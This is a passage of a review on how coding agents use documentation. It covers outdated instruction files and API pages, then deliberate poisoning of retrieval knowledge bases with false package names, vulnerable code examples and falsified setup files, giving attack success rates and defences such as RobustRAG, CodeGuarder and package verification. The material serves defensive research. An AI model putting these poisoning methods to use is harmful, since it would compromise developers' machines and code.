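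Teams differ in how often they update these files. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (*A Few Pages of Markdown*, 2026) found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in company repositories had never changed after the first commit. That figure covers about 14 months and includes tool settings and reusable commands as well as instructions. Ghimire and Damian found that 38% of instruction files in public projects had never changed. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers had modified 59% to 67% of instruction files in more than one commit, depending on the tool. Those changes mostly added text, and the typical commit deleted fewer than 15 words, so outdated lines can survive even in a file that developers update often.

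An unrevised file may still be correct. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) used an existing program to look for names of functions, files and other code elements that no longer existed. The program flagged at least one such name in 23.0% of 356 repositories, usually only one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that 32 were real errors.

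Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, reports a higher rate for popular repositories. In the median instruction file that names any paths, 9.5% to 22% of those paths matched nothing in the repository. But many unmatched paths are examples or point to files that a program generates later. Ghimire and Damian inspected a sample of unmatched paths in their own data and found that only 42% were real errors. They estimate that 2.2% of all the paths are wrong. With an average of about 11 paths per file, that is roughly one wrong path for every four files.

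Developers had fixed 61% of the paths that became outdated, mostly in the commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days. All of these checks cover names, paths or imports, which a program can look up. It remains unknown how often instruction files contain outdated conventions, which agents follow without any error message.

### From instruction files to API documents

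Agents work with instruction files far more than with API documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen) analysed 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent read, searched or wrote documentation. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of these and API references for 1.3%. The true share of API documentation is probably higher, because the data leave out websites and descriptions inside source files.

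Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document. Agents ran a test within three steps of consulting documentation 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in a session. After a failure, their first step was to read code in 31% of cases and documentation in 5%. Agents may therefore find a documentation error that makes something fail, but they are unlikely to look for one otherwise.

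If Xu and Wu are right about the cause, the effect of a wrong API page should depend on how it reaches the model. An agent that finds the page with a search tool receives both the page and the code as tool output, so it may weigh them more evenly. Basic RAG puts the page in the same prompt as the user's request, so a model might treat it more like an instruction, especially if the prompt includes an instruction to rely on the retrieved text, as in the 17-function experiment.

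No known experiment gives a coding agent both a false API page and access to the library's source code. The closest results suggest that the type of error matters most. An agent would probably recover from an outdated parameter on the `ship_cost` page, as agents did from the stale test command, but a wrong unit would give it no reason to open the source. An agent usually can't read the source code of a web service.

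### Checking documents against the code

A team can look for errors in documents before an agent uses them. Treude and Baltes used a program that extracts every word in a document that looks like a code element. It flags each element that was in the code when the document first appeared but is missing from the current code. The check is simple enough to run automatically after every change to the code, but it can't find a false statement about a function that still exists.

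To find such statements, a model has to compare the document's claims with what the code does. *Context-as-AI-Service* (Gawde, Repantis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes a search index for this purpose. The index covers a project's source code, tests, examples and API references. An agent can search it for a behaviour, such as delayed removal, without knowing which file contains the relevant code.

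Gawde and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review the comments in a 900-line source file from one of their company's software development kits. With ordinary tools for reading and searching files, the agent added five missing comments but did not flag any existing comment as wrong. With the index, it added the same five and found two factual errors and two incomplete comments. One comment contained an old method name and misdescribed a parameter. Another implied that a method removed an object immediately, when the removal happened in the next processing cycle.

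In a second task, a series of models wrote a tutorial and confirmed 17 of its claims about the API. A later review using the index found four more problems, including a wrong file address that would have made the code fail. Even agents told to check documentation can therefore miss errors when the evidence is in another file.

These are only two tasks, and Gawde and colleagues counted only findings that the first review had missed and that needed evidence from elsewhere. The results therefore don't show how many errors both reviews missed, or how often the index led to false alarms. More thorough searching may also explain part of the improvement. In the first task, the agent called the model about 18 times per run with the index, compared with two or three times without it, yet finished 22% faster with the index.

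## Documentation falsified on purpose

Most of the experiments so far used errors that nobody chose for their effect. The errors in an outdated page depend on how the software changed, and the page reaches the prompt only if it happens to match a request. An attacker can choose the error and make the page likely to match.

Suppose a model ignores nine in ten accidental errors. The average harm is then small, but an attacker who finds a kind of error the model doesn't ignore can use it every time. The mild losses that Chen and colleagues measured with altered API pages are therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

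An attacker may also want the code to work. If a falsified page for `ship_cost` leads to a program that returns the right price but lets strangers read customers' addresses, the program passes its tests, so neither the pass rate nor a break-even share calculated from it would reflect the harm.

Some studies use "adversarial" for something weaker than deliberate falsification. In *Across Programming Language Silos*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) automatically changed code examples, for instance by reversing logical operators. These changes are closer to accidental errors because nobody chose them to produce a particular result.

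### Chosen answers among millions of texts

Early evidence comes from question answering. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues chose a false answer to each question, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, and added five texts supporting it to the knowledge base. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and counted an attack as successful when the model gave the false answer.

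On one set of general-knowledge questions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, even though the knowledge base held 2,681,468 genuine texts. The size of the knowledge base gave little protection because a retriever returns only the closest matches. If it returns five, all five can be planted texts, leaving the model no accurate text to compare them with.

The simulated attacker knew the questions and could add text, but could not read the knowledge base, query the model or examine the retriever.

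### False packages in code manuals

Programs often import packages, which developers download from public registries such as Python's PyPI. Almost anyone can upload a package, and its code can run as soon as a developer installs it. One false package name in a manual could therefore give an attacker control of a developer's computer.

In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) added falsified pages to collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code documents. Each page recommended a false package in place of a real one. The retriever returned ten documents per request, and an attack succeeded if the generated code imported the false package. The test requests differed from those used to prepare the pages.

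The table shows results for six of the real packages that the false packages imitated. Ye and colleagues report the size of each attack only as a share of the knowledge base.

| Package imitated | Share of knowledge base falsified | Falsified documents in top ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib (Python) | 0.15% | 7.4 | 68% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
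| Pandas (Python) | 0.21% | 6.9 | 36% | 38% | 20% | 23% |
| NumPy (Python) | 0.17% | 4.8 | 19% | 21% | 3% | 4% |
| Requests (Python) | 0.02% | 5.3 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | 0.27% | 9.4 | 63% | 67% | 47% | 96% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 2.81% | 1.7 | 10% | 1% | 4% | 5% |

The paper's summary reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as Matplotlib. For Matplotlib, only one of the six large models tested, GPT-4o-mini, exceeded 50%. GPT-4-Turbo imported the false package in 3% of its answers. Some samples are also very small, and the rates for the Requests library are consistent with a test of only eight prompts.

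The share of the knowledge base that is false is a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. That share was highest for the JavaScript package, but few of the falsified pages reached the prompt and the attack usually failed. In a separate test with Matplotlib and DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once about 0.01% of the knowledge base was false.

Misspelled package names generally worked less well than plausible ones, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to correct typing errors. However, the six large models imported one false package in 20% to 53% of their answers even though its name contained the word "malware".

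### Why code-quality tools found no difference

Ye and colleagues also checked whether ordinary tools could distinguish code written with the falsified knowledge base from code written with a clean one. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer Matplotlib, NumPy and Pandas coding requests once with each. They then ran Bandit to find security problems, Pylint to score general quality, and Flake8 to count syntax and style errors.

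None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. For Matplotlib, Bandit found an average of 0.10 security problems per program with falsified documents and 0.13 with clean ones. Flake8's count for Matplotlib came closest to a significant difference, rising from about 7.7 to 9.2 errors.

Part of the reason is that few of the programs contained the false package. DeepSeek-V3 imported it in 27% of its Matplotlib answers, 16% of its Pandas answers and under 2% of its NumPy answers. The researchers seem to have compared all the answers, so in the NumPy test they were mostly comparing two sets of ordinary code.

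Even so, these tools would probably miss a false import in any single program. They inspect the program's own text, and a line that imports a malicious package is as valid as one that imports a genuine package. A tool has to look up the package itself to detect the attack. A clean report from these tools is therefore not evidence that the documentation was genuine.

Clean reports are generally weak evidence of security. In the review *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that techniques for writing secure code reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. Kadam also found that leading coding agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in one benchmark, even with no attacker involved.

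A language model can also detect some attacks. DeepSeek-V3 did so when Ye and colleagues gave it the retrieved documents, the full prompt or the finished answer. Checking the full prompt worked better than checking the answer alone but took more resources, and the researchers consider detection rates low overall.

### Insecure code examples

An attacker can also plant code that works but contains a security flaw. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. They used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a version containing a real vulnerability and a repaired version. They filled the knowledge base with the repaired versions and added vulnerable ones that resembled the request.

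In the study's best-known result, 48% of the code CodeLlama generated with one planted example was vulnerable. The rate was already 29% with the clean knowledge base, so the planted example added 19 points. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 26% to 42%. Each request had its own planted example, so the result doesn't mean that one document compromised half of all the code.

The figures above come from a retriever that compares meaning, which returned a vulnerable example for 38% of requests. BM25, which matches words, did so for 5%, and with it GPT-4o's rate rose by only three points. But BM25 was much worse at finding the right code, so switching to it would lose much of the benefit of retrieval.

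Attackers who did not know developers' requests had to plant far more vulnerable examples. When Lin and colleagues added about 2,400 vulnerable functions, equal to 20% of the knowledge base, CodeLlama's rate of vulnerable code reached 36%. Keeping requests private therefore offers some protection, although common requests are easy to guess.

A language model classified the programs as vulnerable or not, and it was right in 72% to 84% of the cases people checked, depending on the programming language. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the direction of the effect is clearer because all four models wrote less secure code with either retriever.

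In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested planted examples made for particular tasks and weaknesses. They added 85 to a knowledge base of 12,053 entries, or 0.7% of the total, with at most one for each task. An attack counted as successful only if the planted example was among the three documents retrieved and another language model judged that the generated code had the chosen weakness.

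All 85 planted examples reached the prompt. The attack succeeded in 79 cases (93%) with Code Llama and in 68 cases (80%) with each of Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted examples with their secure originals, Code Llama still wrote code with the weakness in 25 cases (29%), so the planted examples account for about 64 of its 93 percentage points.

Rewording the requests only reduced the number of successful attacks from 79 to 78. For 50 requests that the attacker had not anticipated, a planted example reached the prompt eight times, and six of the eight resulting programs had the weakness. Code Llama's results with secure examples suggest that some of the six might have had it even without a planted example.

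All three models are fairly small, so stronger ones may resist planted documents better. In both studies, these documents were code examples rather than API descriptions. Chen and colleagues found that models relied on example code more than on any other part of an API page, so a falsified example in a manual would probably have a similar effect.

### Falsified setup instructions

Coding agents also install software, often by following a project's documentation. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents ordinary Python projects with falsified setup files and asked them to install everything. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program through which the model reads files and runs commands. The agents had only the project's files, with no fixed knowledge base to search. An agent passed if it avoided or reported the problem before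 installing anything.

Agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings of package names but almost never objected when the documentation sent them to an untrusted server for a package. The model can check a familiar name against what it learned in training, but an unfamiliar server address may be legitimate, as it is in many real projects.

The result depended on the coding harness as well as the model. In one test, the same model caught an untrusted server in all ten runs with one harness but in only nine of 30 with another. With a different server, the second harness did better. A team can't assume that a model's safety record with one harness will hold with another.

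Training agents to ignore commands in retrieved text does not solve this problem, because a falsified example may not contain any commands. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tested documentation for add-on skills that agents can load. According to Bagmar and Saraf, explicit malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defences in these tests, while the same harmful code inside documentation succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

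### Control over who can write to the knowledge base

All of these attacks require the attacker to place text where the system will find it. Restricting who can add or change documents would block the outside attacker in each experiment, but none of the studies measured how well such restrictions work, for code or for question answering.

Many knowledge bases copy from sources anyone can edit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Ye and colleagues expect company knowledge bases to contain material from the web too, and an employee could also falsify a page. Changes to documentation may also get less scrutiny than changes to code. Bagmar and Saraf note that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically.

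Reviewing every change takes time, and slow reviews leave more pages out of date. A team that restricts editing to prevent sabotage, which is a small risk, could therefore end up with more accidental errors.

### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG limits how much one document can influence the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the model answers the question ten times, each time from a different retrieved passage. A program discards any answer of "I don't know" and counts how many of the remaining answers contain each important word. If all ten answers remain, it keeps only words that appear in at least two of them. The model then writes a final answer from those words without seeing the passages.

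When one of ten passages was falsified, attacks on ordinary retrieval succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the attack. RobustRAG reduced this to 15% or less. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that the answer would stay right whatever the attacker wrote in that passage. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they could prove this for 38% of one set of news questions. Without an attack, the model with RobustRAG answered 71% of the set correctly, about the same as with ordinary retrieval.

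Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The method also did worse on longer texts. With the word-counting version, Mistral's score for writing short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 even without an attack. The proof no longer holds once half of the passages are false.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method only on question answering and biographies, and it may not transfer well to code. Several pages often agree on the answer to a news question, whereas a private function such as `ship_cost` may have only one page. If that page is false, the model answers "I don't know" for each of the other nine passages, and the method counts only the false answer. Two correct programs can also use different words, and lines taken from several programs may not work together. In the Matplotlib attack, seven of the ten retrieved documents were false, which is beyond the method's limit.

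### Security guidance and package checks

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeGuarder, one of two other defences that researchers have tested on code. CodeGuarder retrieves notes on known vulnerabilities and their fixes and adds them to the prompt. It improved the security of generated code by an average of 31.5% under one kind of attack and 21.9% under another.

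It was less effective against the task-specific examples that Gadey and colleagues planted.

| Model | Attack success without CodeGuarder | Attack success with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |

With Code Llama, the planted example remained in the prompt alongside the guidance in 84 of 85 cases, so the model had to follow one or the other. The guidance also raised the average response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds and nearly doubled the number of tokens.

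A fixed check can guard against false packages without relying on the model's judgement. Bagmar and Saraf tested a program that verifies each package's name, source and version before an agent installs it, and report that it closed most of the gap. Security reminders in the prompt helped only with the kind of problem they mentioned. The agents raised no false alarms on projects without an attack, but the researchers tested only a narrow range of such projects.

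A stricter version allows only packages on an approved list. Ye and colleagues discuss this version but did not test it. They warn that it could push developers further towards the few popular packages that models already favour, and someone would have to approve each new package. Neither check would detect an insecure function that the model writes itself, or a false unit on the `ship_cost` page.
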